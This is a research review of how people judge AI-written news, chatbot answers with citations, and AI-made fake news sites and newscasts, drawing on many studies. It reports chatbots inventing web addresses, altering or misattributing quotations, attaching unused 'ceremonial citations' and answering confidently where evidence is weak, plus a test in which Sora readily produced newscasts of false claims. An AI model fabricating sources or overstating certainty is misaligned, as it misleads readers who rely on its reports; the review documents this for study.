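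Kolo and colleagues added false news to the comparison by giving each of 263 people one of three texts about COVID-19: an article from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a conspiracy text that had circulated on WhatsApp, or an automated text from a Bavarian broadcaster's newsletter. Readers found the automated text about as credible as the newspaper article and about as hard to read as the conspiracy text. The study used only one text of each type, so the result may depend as much on those particular texts as on who or what wrote them.

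Language models made it possible to generate articles without templates. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that could write an article to fit a given headline, date and outlet. Human raters scored articles from 1 to 3 on the question "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?" Articles from propaganda sites averaged 2.19 and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42, but its versions of ordinary news scored below the journalists' originals. These scores measure an article's style more than whether raters believed it.

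The most careful recent comparison is *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo et al., 2026). In May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland to one of three groups. One group read excerpts from political articles on the website of SRF, the Swiss public broadcaster. Another read versions that ChatGPT had rewritten from the full articles. The third read new articles that ChatGPT had written from only the original title and opening summary. Everyone read two excerpts of at most 150 words and rated them from 1 to 5 before learning how they were produced.

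Ratings for expertise, readability and credibility barely differed from those of the human-written articles, with effect sizes from −0.05 to 0.11. A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small, so Gilardi and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They could rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points on the five-point scale for all three qualities.

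Readers gave the fully AI-written articles the same marks, even though the only reporting behind them was a title and a summary. But "credibility" in this experiment meant how biased, fair and objective the text seemed. Readers did not rate its accuracy, so the experiment supports the claim that AI news reads as well as a journalist's but leaves open whether people believe it as much.

Gilardi and colleagues then told participants how the articles were produced. Those in the AI groups were more willing to continue reading than those who had read journalists' work (d = 0.53 for AI-assisted articles and 0.61 for AI-written ones). The researchers attribute this to curiosity, and some people may have wanted to look for signs of AI. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to read AI-generated news in future. In an earlier Swiss survey they cite, only 29% of people said they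 would read news written entirely by AI.

Yang and colleagues ran a newer test with articles from late 2025. Their 140 participants, all journalism or communication students, each read four pairs of articles, one by a journalist and one by DeepSeek, without knowing which was which. Overall, they rated DeepSeek's articles higher. Chinese students strongly preferred them, while Vietnamese students showed no significant preference. Participants rated the AI articles higher on headline fit, adequate coverage of the subject, readability and sentence structure, but not on perceived accuracy or use of sources, the two qualities closest to verification.

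Four pairs of articles per country is a small sample for a claim about AI news in general. Still, AI prose used to match journalists' work on credibility but score lower on readability, and now it matches or beats their work on both. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people used to link quality of form with quality of content too quickly, and that ChatGPT broke the link.

### What readers look for in news they know is AI-written

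Gilardi and colleagues measured quality with scales that Sundar developed in the 1990s for news written by journalists. Readers may judge machine-written news by other standards. Wasdahl (2025), in *Machine credibility*, looked for those standards with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that tend to rise and fall together. For example, if readers who call an article "clear" also tend to call it "concise", both ratings may reflect a single judgement.

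Wasdahl surveyed readers to collect 26 words they used to describe AI-generated news, then had readers rate articles on those words. In both surveys, readers knew from the start that AI had generated the articles. Factor analysis of the ratings gave five factors when they were kept uncorrelated (quality, engagement, alienation, effort and coherence) and nine when they were allowed to correlate (credibility, prolixity, engagement, substance, clarity, alienation, complexity, effort and neutrality).

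Wasdahl chose the labels, but engagement, alienation and effort appeared in both analyses, so they are the safest findings. Credibility appeared as a separate factor only in the longer list. The scales of Gilardi and colleagues have no direct counterpart to alienation or effort, so an article can match a journalist's on every item there and still strike readers as cold or lazy once they know its origin. The effort factor also fits the University of Kansas byline research, in which readers' opinion of an article correlated with how much work they thought a human had done.

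The surveys had no group that read the same articles under a journalist's name. Wasdahl instead compared the factors with those in older studies of human-written news. Readers may therefore have felt alienated by the prose itself or by knowing a machine wrote it.

### Telling AI text from human text

As models improved, readers' accuracy in recognising their output fell towards chance. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, people judged whether a model had written news articles of about 200 words. They were right 86% of the time for a control model and 52% for the largest GPT-3, when guessing would give 50%. *AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (2024), a later Italian test, used open models from Meta. Readers spotted a small model's output 85% of the time and that of a larger model with extra training 65% of the time.

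People fail to recognize AI-written text partly because they use the wrong clues. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written personal profiles for job sites, dating sites and home rentals. In the three main experiments, accuracy was 50 to 52%. Neither a bonus for correct answers nor immediate feedback raised it much. Yet participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they must have been relying on shared clues.

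Repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to be AI-written, and participants were somewhat more likely to identify them as such. But participants also took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although profiles with mistakes were 15% less likely to be AI-written and most profiles with long words were written by people. Mentions of family and the use of "I" made a profile seem human, though neither reliably indicated a human author. Participants could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on nonsense and repetition. When the researchers selected AI profiles with the features participants associated with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

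News stories rarely mention the writer's family or say "I", so readers who take these as signs of a human writer would mistake a real reporter's work for AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a similar pattern in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paired articles from American publications such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times* with AI articles on the same subjects. Four people who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI. They tended to attribute any neutral tone to AI, and they were confident in their answers.

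By contrast, five people who often used AI for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same set and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Across 300 articles, including some by a stronger model and some that the researchers had reworked to evade detection, the group's majority vote was wrong once. No one had trained them. They knew which words AI overused, noticed vague and optimistic conclusions, and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. A subtler sign was that human reporters repeatedly write "says", while AI tends to use "notes" and "explains".

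The difference matters a great deal outside the laboratory, where people still write most articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes an audit of 186,000 online newspaper articles from summer 2025, in which detection software flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Suppose 90 of 1,000 articles come from AI. At the error rates above, the inexperienced readers would flag about 51 of those 90, along with 470 of the 910 human articles, so an article they flagged would be about as likely to be AI-written as one picked at random. The experienced readers would flag 83 of the AI articles and 36 of the human ones, and would be right about 70% of the time. This estimate is generous, since articles that are only partly AI-written are presumably harder to spot.

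Five people are too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues found one person who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. They all knew that their job was to find AI text. The skill also did not always carry over to new models. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, after relying too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing.

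Popular clues to AI writing also go out of date quickly. In *The Economist*'s tests, only Claude used the long dash more than human writers did, and ChatGPT used it least, though many readers treat the dash as proof of AI. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, uses the dash often and told the Reuters Institute that he now worries about being taken for a machine. He recommends checking a text's source and looking for the same information elsewhere.

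*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found little difference in how people rated human and AI-written news, but its evidence is weaker than that result suggests. The study collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on short pieces of news, using models up to GPT-4o. Participants rated separately how human and how legitimate each piece seemed, and the scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely. But machines wrote about 98% of the pieces. If the judgements were spread evenly, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a small difference. The published counts are also inconsistent, because the paper says each person rated at least five pieces, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgements. Participants who said they knew more about fake news did judge more accurately, which is consistent with the idea that experience helps.

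### Whether readers believe it

Far fewer experiments test belief by asking people whether a text's claims are true, and those that do find small differences between AI and human writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises one by Spitale and colleagues, who showed 697 people true and false tweets written by GPT-3 and by real users. Participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets as false when a person had written them, scoring 0.92 against 0.89.

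A much broader experiment, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, covered 27 European countries. People rated AI-written headlines as slightly more real than human-written ones, with averages of 2.40 and 2.34. They judged 47% of the AI headlines mostly or completely real, compared with 44% of the human ones. Whether the headline was true mattered much more, with averages of 2.60 for real news and 2.15 for fake. People were almost equally willing to share AI and human headlines.

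On this evidence, readers believe AI-written news about as much as news written by people, perhaps slightly more. Fluency alone doesn't convince them, since more than half of the AI headlines failed to do so. But tweets and headlines leave little room to sound like a reporter, and none of these experiments measured belief in the specific claims of a full AI-written article.

Believing AI and human text equally is a problem if the AI text is less accurate, and the newspaper audit suggests it often is. Articles that the software flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as articles it classed as human-written. Part of that gap may reflect who uses AI, because flagged articles were more common in small local outlets. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 94% of publishers had not disclosed any AI use.

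The errors can also be hard to recognize. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM reporting tasks based on 300 documents about TikTok lawsuits and policy, and found at least one hallucination in 30% of the answers. In most cases, the tools had added unsupported descriptions of sources or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers. In Eastmere, "a parent said the water tasted of metal" would become "the water tastes of metal", which is shorter and reads more smoothly but leaves out the source.

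## Why do cited sources and confident wording make chatbot answers seem checked?

One in five people in Britain now get news from a chatbot or from the AI summary above search results, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom (described in Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In an international survey by the Reuters Institute, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news (Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*). A manager at the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences. That is largely true, but chatbot answers have presentation cues of their own.

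### The cues in a chatbot's answer

Numbered links are the most obvious cue. Like a footnote, a numeral after a sentence suggests that somebody found the fact on a particular page. Most readers don't seem to follow the links. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people said they verified AI answers, especially about health or politics. Both findings are self-reported and probably overstate how often anyone looks.

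Naming an outlet, as in "according to the BBC", lends the answer that outlet's reputation. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos poll of 1,000 people in Britain, run for a publishers' trade body. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the answer. The figure was about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. These differences are much larger than the small average effect of outlet names and logos in experiments on news readers. But they are correlations, and people who trust the press may also be readier to trust an answer that draws on it. The trade body also has an interest in showing that AI companies depend on its members.

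Headings and bullet points make an answer look like an organised briefing. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study with the BBC, had journalists grade answers to news questions. In one answer, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the AI search engine Perplexity put two quotations under the heading "Key Quotes". It had altered one, and the other did not appear in the source it cited. The Georgian broadcaster GPB said in the same study that some answers "read like polished news articles". These are journalists' impressions, and none of the experiments below varied headings or bullet points on their own.

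The evidence on length is also weak. The "length implies strength" heuristic predicts that people will find long answers more convincing, but the two main experiments on chatbot citations did not vary length and used only answers of a few sentences or a few short paragraphs.

The last cue is the absence of doubt. Reporters are supposed to say when they can't confirm something, so readers may assume that a flat statement has been confirmed. Chatbots rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of its test questions in August 2024 and to none a year later, after they had started searching the web. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test in which five chatbots refused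 two of 250 health questions and answered the rest confidently, with few caveats.

Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU cites, say models guess because of how developers train and test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. A confident tone may therefore be a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

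### Li and Aral's experiment on AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effects of links and expressions of doubt on a large American sample, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. In January 2024 they entered nine queries into Google and saved the AI-generated answers. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The others were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

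In March and April 2024, 4,927 adults each rated all nine answers in random order. Li and Aral recruited them online to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, though only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups of about 800, and the answers were worded the same for every group.

The baseline group saw the text with no links and learned that AI had written it. A second group saw it styled as an ordinary search result and learned that AI had not written it. Each of the other four groups saw the AI answer with one addition: clickable links, coloured highlights showing how certain each statement was, a line giving the percentage of users who found such answers helpful, or a paragraph on how Google's AI search worked.

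Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust, which is close to what other researchers call message credibility. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Version of the answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
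|---|---|---|
| With links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With highlighted uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With other users' feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

*Changes are in points on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain AI answer (Li and Aral).*

Links reliably raised trust, but only by 0.09, which is less than a tenth of the spread of individual ratings and about half the effect Traberg and colleagues found for putting a real outlet's name on a false headline. The gain was larger among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology. Feedback from other users made little difference on average because positive feedback raised trust and negative feedback lowered it. Answers that few people had supposedly found helpful scored 0.21 lower than answers that most people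 had.

To test whether faulty links affect trust, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers. They replaced one link with a broken link in five answers and with a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Everyone in the links group saw a mixture of sound and faulty versions. Trust was only 0.02 lower for the faulty versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

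The paper concludes that links create trust even when they are invalid. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because each faulty answer had only one bad link among its sources. People did not notice, or did not mind, a single bad link, but the experiment didn't test how they would react if every link were bad. The estimate is also imprecise enough that the bad link could have reduced trust by about 0.05, roughly half of what the links added.

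The two remaining answers already had faulty sources when Google produced them. When asked how governments can fight inflation, Google's AI recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Yet inflation was one of only three topics where links significantly raised trust.

Participants who were shown links spent about six seconds longer on each page than the baseline group and made about one extra click for every three pages, so they opened few of the links even if every extra click was on one. They looked longest at the first answer, but those whose first answer had a bad link trusted it no less than the others did.

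### What happens when an answer shows doubt

Li and Aral's experiment copied the highlighting in Google's chatbot, where green meant that Google had found web content similar to the statement and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. The researchers chose the colours by hand, marking statements with valid sources in green and statements with conflicting evidence online in orange. Each person saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange.

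Highlights lowered trust more than links raised it. Li and Aral report that both versions, orange alone and orange with green, lowered trust, but orange-only answers scored 0.34 lower than two-colour ones. The average loss across the two versions was 0.16, so most of it must have come from the orange-only answers, unless people saw very few of them. No group saw green alone, so the experiment doesn't show that signs of confidence reduce trust.

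Some of the lost trust was deserved, because the claims marked in orange really were in dispute. But the result is awkward for companies that want to be honest about uncertainty, because people trusted an answer more when its weak points were not marked, even though the text and evidence were the same.

### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a website in March 2024. The website passed the questions to GPT-4, cut the answers to three sentences and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numerals, and hovering over one revealed a web address.

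GPT-4 wrote each answer without using the citations. The website then searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the top results as "valid" citations. For a random subset of participants, it instead attached web addresses it had found for other people's questions.

Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one averaged 8.10, and answers with five averaged 8.17. The increase from zero to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. This suggests that people respond more to whether an answer has a source than to how many it has.

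Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations, though less than valid ones did. In their statistical model, valid citations added 0.39 points over no citations, and making them random took away 0.27. Random citations therefore came out about 0.13 above none.

The last of the three figures is the least certain. Ding and colleagues report no separate test of it, and a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the true gain could be zero. Their analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. The safer conclusion is that random citations did no measurable harm compared with no citations.

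It isn't obvious why random citations did worse than valid ones, since participants checked the sources of only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If random citations lowered scores only when participants checked them, those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to bring the average down by 0.27. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Part of the gap may be a chance difference between the 87 people who received random citations and the 110 who received valid ones.

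People who checked a citation also gave the answer a lower rating. They checked by holding the mouse over the citation number, which showed the source's web address but not whether the page supported the answer. Ding and colleagues explain the result with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People who already doubted an answer were more likely to look at its source, so their doubt could explain both the check and the low rating.

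People who checked citations may have lost trust because they saw an irrelevant address, but two findings make this less likely to be the main explanation. The link between checking and low trust remained after the researchers accounted for whether the citations were random, and people who checked a random citation did not rate the following answers any lower. However, the researchers didn't assign participants to check or not, so the experiment can't show whether checking lowers trust.

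Neither this experiment nor Li and Aral's covered breaking news, and both took place in early 2024. People who have since used AI search for years may pay either more or less attention to links.

### ChatGPT's verdict on a headline

A chatbot can also assess the accuracy of stories from elsewhere. In the experiment by Hoq and colleagues, 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they were to share them. One group saw the headlines with no assessment. Another saw ChatGPT's verdict on each: accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. A third saw political bias ratings from Ground News, a service that shows how much left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets are covering a story, and a fourth saw those ratings reversed. The researchers also randomly varied the numbers of likes, shares and comments.

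People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. Some of that gap would probably have appeared anyway, because the headlines ChatGPT called accurate may have been more plausible to begin with. In the comparison between groups, which is less affected by this problem, all the assessments raised perceived accuracy on average, including the reversed bias ratings. The genuine Ground News ratings raised it most, with ChatGPT close behind, although the paper's title ranks AI signals above institutions. ChatGPT raised willingness to share the most.

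ChatGPT's advantage was that it worked fairly evenly across political groups. The Ground News ratings had a strong effect when a headline matched a person's politics and a much weaker one when it didn't, and they persuaded conservatives less than liberals or moderates. ChatGPT's even effect fits the machine heuristic, the belief that computers are neutral, but its verdict also directly answered the question participants were asked, while a bias rating describes who is covering a story. Likes, shares and comments made no significant difference to either rating.

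### How often assistants get their sources wrong

Readers could reasonably trust cited answers if the citations were usually sound. The EBU study is the broadest check on whether they are. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

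Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It often attributed a claim to a broadcaster with a phrase such as "according to" and then linked to a different outlet or to nothing.

The 31% includes answers with no links at all, so it is not the share with false citations. The journalists found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced credible-looking addresses that did not exist, sometimes on the broadcasters' own websites. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The unused pages included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations", meaning that they give an impression of research without supporting the claims. Readers in the experiments seldom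 checked for these faults.

Quotations were also unreliable. Of 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with its accuracy.

Several features of the study may have pushed the error rates up. The assistants were told to use the broadcasters' material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this prompted some of Gemini's false attributions. The graders worked for organisations that object to the way AI companies use their journalism. Grading standards probably varied too, since the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. But the BBC's own share fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this study, even though the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

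The public was more confident in AI summaries than the graders were. In BBC research published alongside the study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. An outlet whose name makes an answer more convincing can therefore lose trust because of the AI's mistakes.

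A July 2026 Advanced Television report still quoted the 2025 error rates, and newer tests use different questions. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact reports that the answers were mostly accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind its more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated facts as current, applied one British nation's rules to the whole country and attributed claims to sources unevenly. Jordaan (2026) reports a similar pattern of correct facts with poor context and judgement in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*.

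Chatbots also did well in a test that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, run by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot answer in late 2026 is therefore probably more accurate than the 2025 figures suggest, but readers still can't tell from the links and confident tone which answers to doubt.

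### When the model trusts the logo

People can also upload a screenshot of a news story, including the masthead, and ask a chatbot whether to believe it. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested how seven models that read images respond to mastheads. They put the names or logos of eight real outlets on screenshots of six neutral articles, asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no".

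In the most closely studied model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds were about 550 to 1 in favour of "yes" for *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 against it for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The order of the eight outlets largely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, with a correlation of 0.88, although the model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the website's ranking. Logos with no readable names produced a similar order, so the model had learned what the logos look like as well as the names.

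Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each story, one well sourced and one full of warning signs. The model called the bad version credible when it carried a reputable masthead, and the outlet's identity counted about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the text. Across the models, the outlet's name, logo or web address could override the evidence, but a named author, a quoted authority or the page layout could not. When the researchers adjusted the internal signal that carried the outlet's reputation, the override shrank by 41%, which is good evidence that the model was using that signal.

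Part of this result comes from the wording of the question, which was about the source, and it is sensible to consider the masthead when judging a source. The models might have given the text more weight if asked whether the article's claims were true. They were also small by current standards, though the larger ones among them tended to respond more strongly to outlets.

The experiment had no human participants, so it did not directly test how readers judge a masthead. It does suggest that a chatbot may tell people a source is credible because of its logo. For example, somebody could paste a real broadcaster's logo onto the invented story about lead in Eastmere's school taps. If a parent uploads a screenshot and the chatbot relies on the logo to call the source credible, the parent may take this for a second opinion. The results of Hoq and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answer would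 affect what the parent believes, but neither study tested the two steps together.

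## How are news cues used on AI-made news sites and newscasts?

Some TikTok accounts put real broadcasters' logos on stories the broadcasters never ran. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, documented 101 such accounts posing as Telemundo, CNN, Fox News and other outlets. Most copied only the logo and used a generic handle such as "breaking_us", while about a quarter put a version of the outlet's name in the handle. They posted fake immigration arrests and AI-made stories about world affairs. By the time Indicator reported them to TikTok, they had 5.5 million followers and more than 200 million views.

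View counts are a poor measure of belief. An account can get a view that might earn money when someone pauses for only about three seconds, whether that person laughs and scrolls on or believes every word. Following an account takes a deliberate choice, but people also follow accounts that amuse them. Most of the evidence on audiences for AI-made news consists of view and follower counts. The few experiments that measured trust or persuasion were mostly about websites.

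### Newscasts made with AI

A newscast gives viewers many more cues than a logo does, such as a reporter on location and a practised delivery. China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced a stilted AI anchor in 2018, and in 2023 the analysis firm Graphika exposed "Wolf News", an invented outlet whose AI presenters promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. In 2025 Google's Veo 3, which generates eight-second videos with matching sound, made the newscast format available to anyone with a subscription.

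In *These hyper-realistic AI generated news anchors are fooling the internet*, Nilsson-Julien describes a widely shared clip in which an anchor announces that Canada has declared war on the United States and hands over to a reporter at the border. Seven seconds in, the reporter reveals the joke, saying that there is no war and the whole clip is AI-generated, so anyone who scrolled on after three seconds saw only the declaration of war.

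Viewers' comments offer some evidence of how people interpreted such clips. *Fact check* (Ghaedi and Sidibe, 2025) describes a fake street interview in Britain with a red post box, flags and a reporter holding a microphone. A passer-by says she will vote for Reform, a right-wing party, and one viewer commented, "I wonder how much they paid her to say that." The cues had apparently convinced this viewer that the scene was real, though not that the woman was sincere. Viewers of other clips asked whether they were real, even when the clips were clearly marked as AI. Only some viewers write comments, so comments can't show what share of viewers a clip fooled.

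The timing of a clip probably matters as much as its look. After an airline crash in 2025, dozens of TikTok videos showed AI avatars dressed as CNN or BBC reporters, giving invented casualty figures. Many stayed up for hours while people were searching for news and journalists had not yet confirmed the facts. Some clips from the summer of 2025 had obvious flaws, such as banners full of nonsense words or microphones marked only "NEWS". Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, warned at the time that tips for spotting fakes by these flaws might not be relevant six months later.

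Rubinson and Chomnalez (October 2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested how readily a video generator would present false claims as news. They asked OpenAI's Sora 2 to illustrate each of the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, excluding those about named officials. It produced videos for 16, including 11 on the first attempt. Most were news broadcasts in which an anchor delivered the false claim. In one, a broadcaster falsely reported that Pakistan had given Iran ten fighter jets. Some repeat attempts asked for a news report, so the test can't show how often Sora would choose that format without being asked. The analysts found the videos convincing despite some mismatched lip movements, but did not test them on viewers.

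Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos shared as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed antifa protesters. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to believe them even though Sora's watermark was still visible.

Advertisers use the format too. The Star's *Is that a newscast or a sales pitch?* describes a video in which an influencer reacts to a television report about "insane payouts" for accident victims in California. The report has an anchor, a CNN logo and a "BREAKING NEWS" banner. The influencer's reaction adds another cue by suggesting that someone else has seen the report and taken it seriously. The number of people who responded to the pitch is unknown.

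By 2026 some producers were running whole networks of channels for such videos. DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, described 26 of these channels, in English and Russian, in *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). Many had words like "news", "report" or "fact" in their names, and five had AI anchors behind digital news desks. The channels summarised real events, such as negotiations over the war in Ukraine, and added invented ones in the same neutral tone. On 2 January 2026, for example, a channel called Expert News falsely announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

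The channels had nearly two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but one channel accounted for more than a billion of those views. Some of the accounts were years older than the operation, and DFRLab suspects that their owners repurposed them in 2025, so the total may include views of earlier, unrelated videos. DFRLab argues that the accurate stories built trust that made the invented ones more persuasive. This is plausible, but the researchers did not question the channels' viewers.

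The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) reports a similar mixture on 30 TikTok accounts that posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. Channel NewsAsia, which reported the investigation, said 98% of the presenters were AI-generated and close to 90% of the videos made false or misleading claims about Singapore and Malaysia. The scripts typically opened with a true event. Other clips rely on urgency. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked a fake broadcast titled "Sad News: 30 Minutes Ago In Ohio, JD Vance Was Confirmed As...". The title gives a time and a place but breaks off before the news.

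Some operations impersonate specific organisations. NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target* describes a Russian campaign known as Matryoshka, which made AI videos styled as NewsGuard reports after NewsGuard had written about it. The campaign had already impersonated 75 other media organisations and government bodies, including the BBC, CNN and the FBI.

An artificial anchor can also present real reporting. In August 2024, after a disputed election and a crackdown on the press, Venezuelan journalists launched a series of 15 videos with two AI presenters called "Bestie" and "Buddy", so that no reporter had to appear on camera. Viewers could not have known from the presenters' appearance that journalists had gathered the facts.

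### How many AI-made news sites there are

AI-written articles can make a website look like a working news outlet. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that NewsGuard's first count, in 2023, found 49 such sites. In March 2026, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put the number at 3,006 in 16 languages. To be listed, a site must get a substantial part of its content from AI and publish it without significant human oversight or clear disclosure. Its layout, bland name or other typical features of a news site must also suggest that journalists write it. Typical names include *Times Business News* and *Business Post*.

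NewsGuard's count measures the supply of these sites, and part of its growth comes from better searching. NewsGuard now finds sites with software from Pangram Labs, and its analysts check the results. The 2025 audit of American newspapers also used Pangram's detector. NewsGuard says that the number of sites more than doubled in a year and is rising by 300 to 500 a month. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate tally of more than 15,000 sites in French alone, which suggests that NewsGuard's list is far from complete or that the two counts define such sites differently. Many of these sites depend on automatically placed advertising, so clicks matter more to their income than whether readers believe them.

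### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly.org, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, switched to AI partway through its operation, which makes it an unusually good test of what AI adds. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. The site had a professional template, invented journalists and a constant supply of stories. Most of the stories served as cover for more than a dozen fabricated ones, largely about corruption in Ukraine.

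Until 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word from other sites, mainly partisan American ones and the Russian state outlet RT. After that they had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles, often with instructions about the political slant. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in a busy period before the switch. The researchers chose that period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the gain.

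The site also covered a wider range of subjects. The average score for the breadth of topics within each article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues suggest the operators wanted this breadth to make the site look like a professional newspaper, but accept that it may have been a side effect of the new method.

To test whether publishing more articles had made the site less credible, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. The articles looked as they had on the site. Participants rated how far they agreed with the main point and how credible they found the website. Both kinds of article raised agreement well above its baseline. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The site's credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 between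 the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by the reported significance level, the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 0.05.

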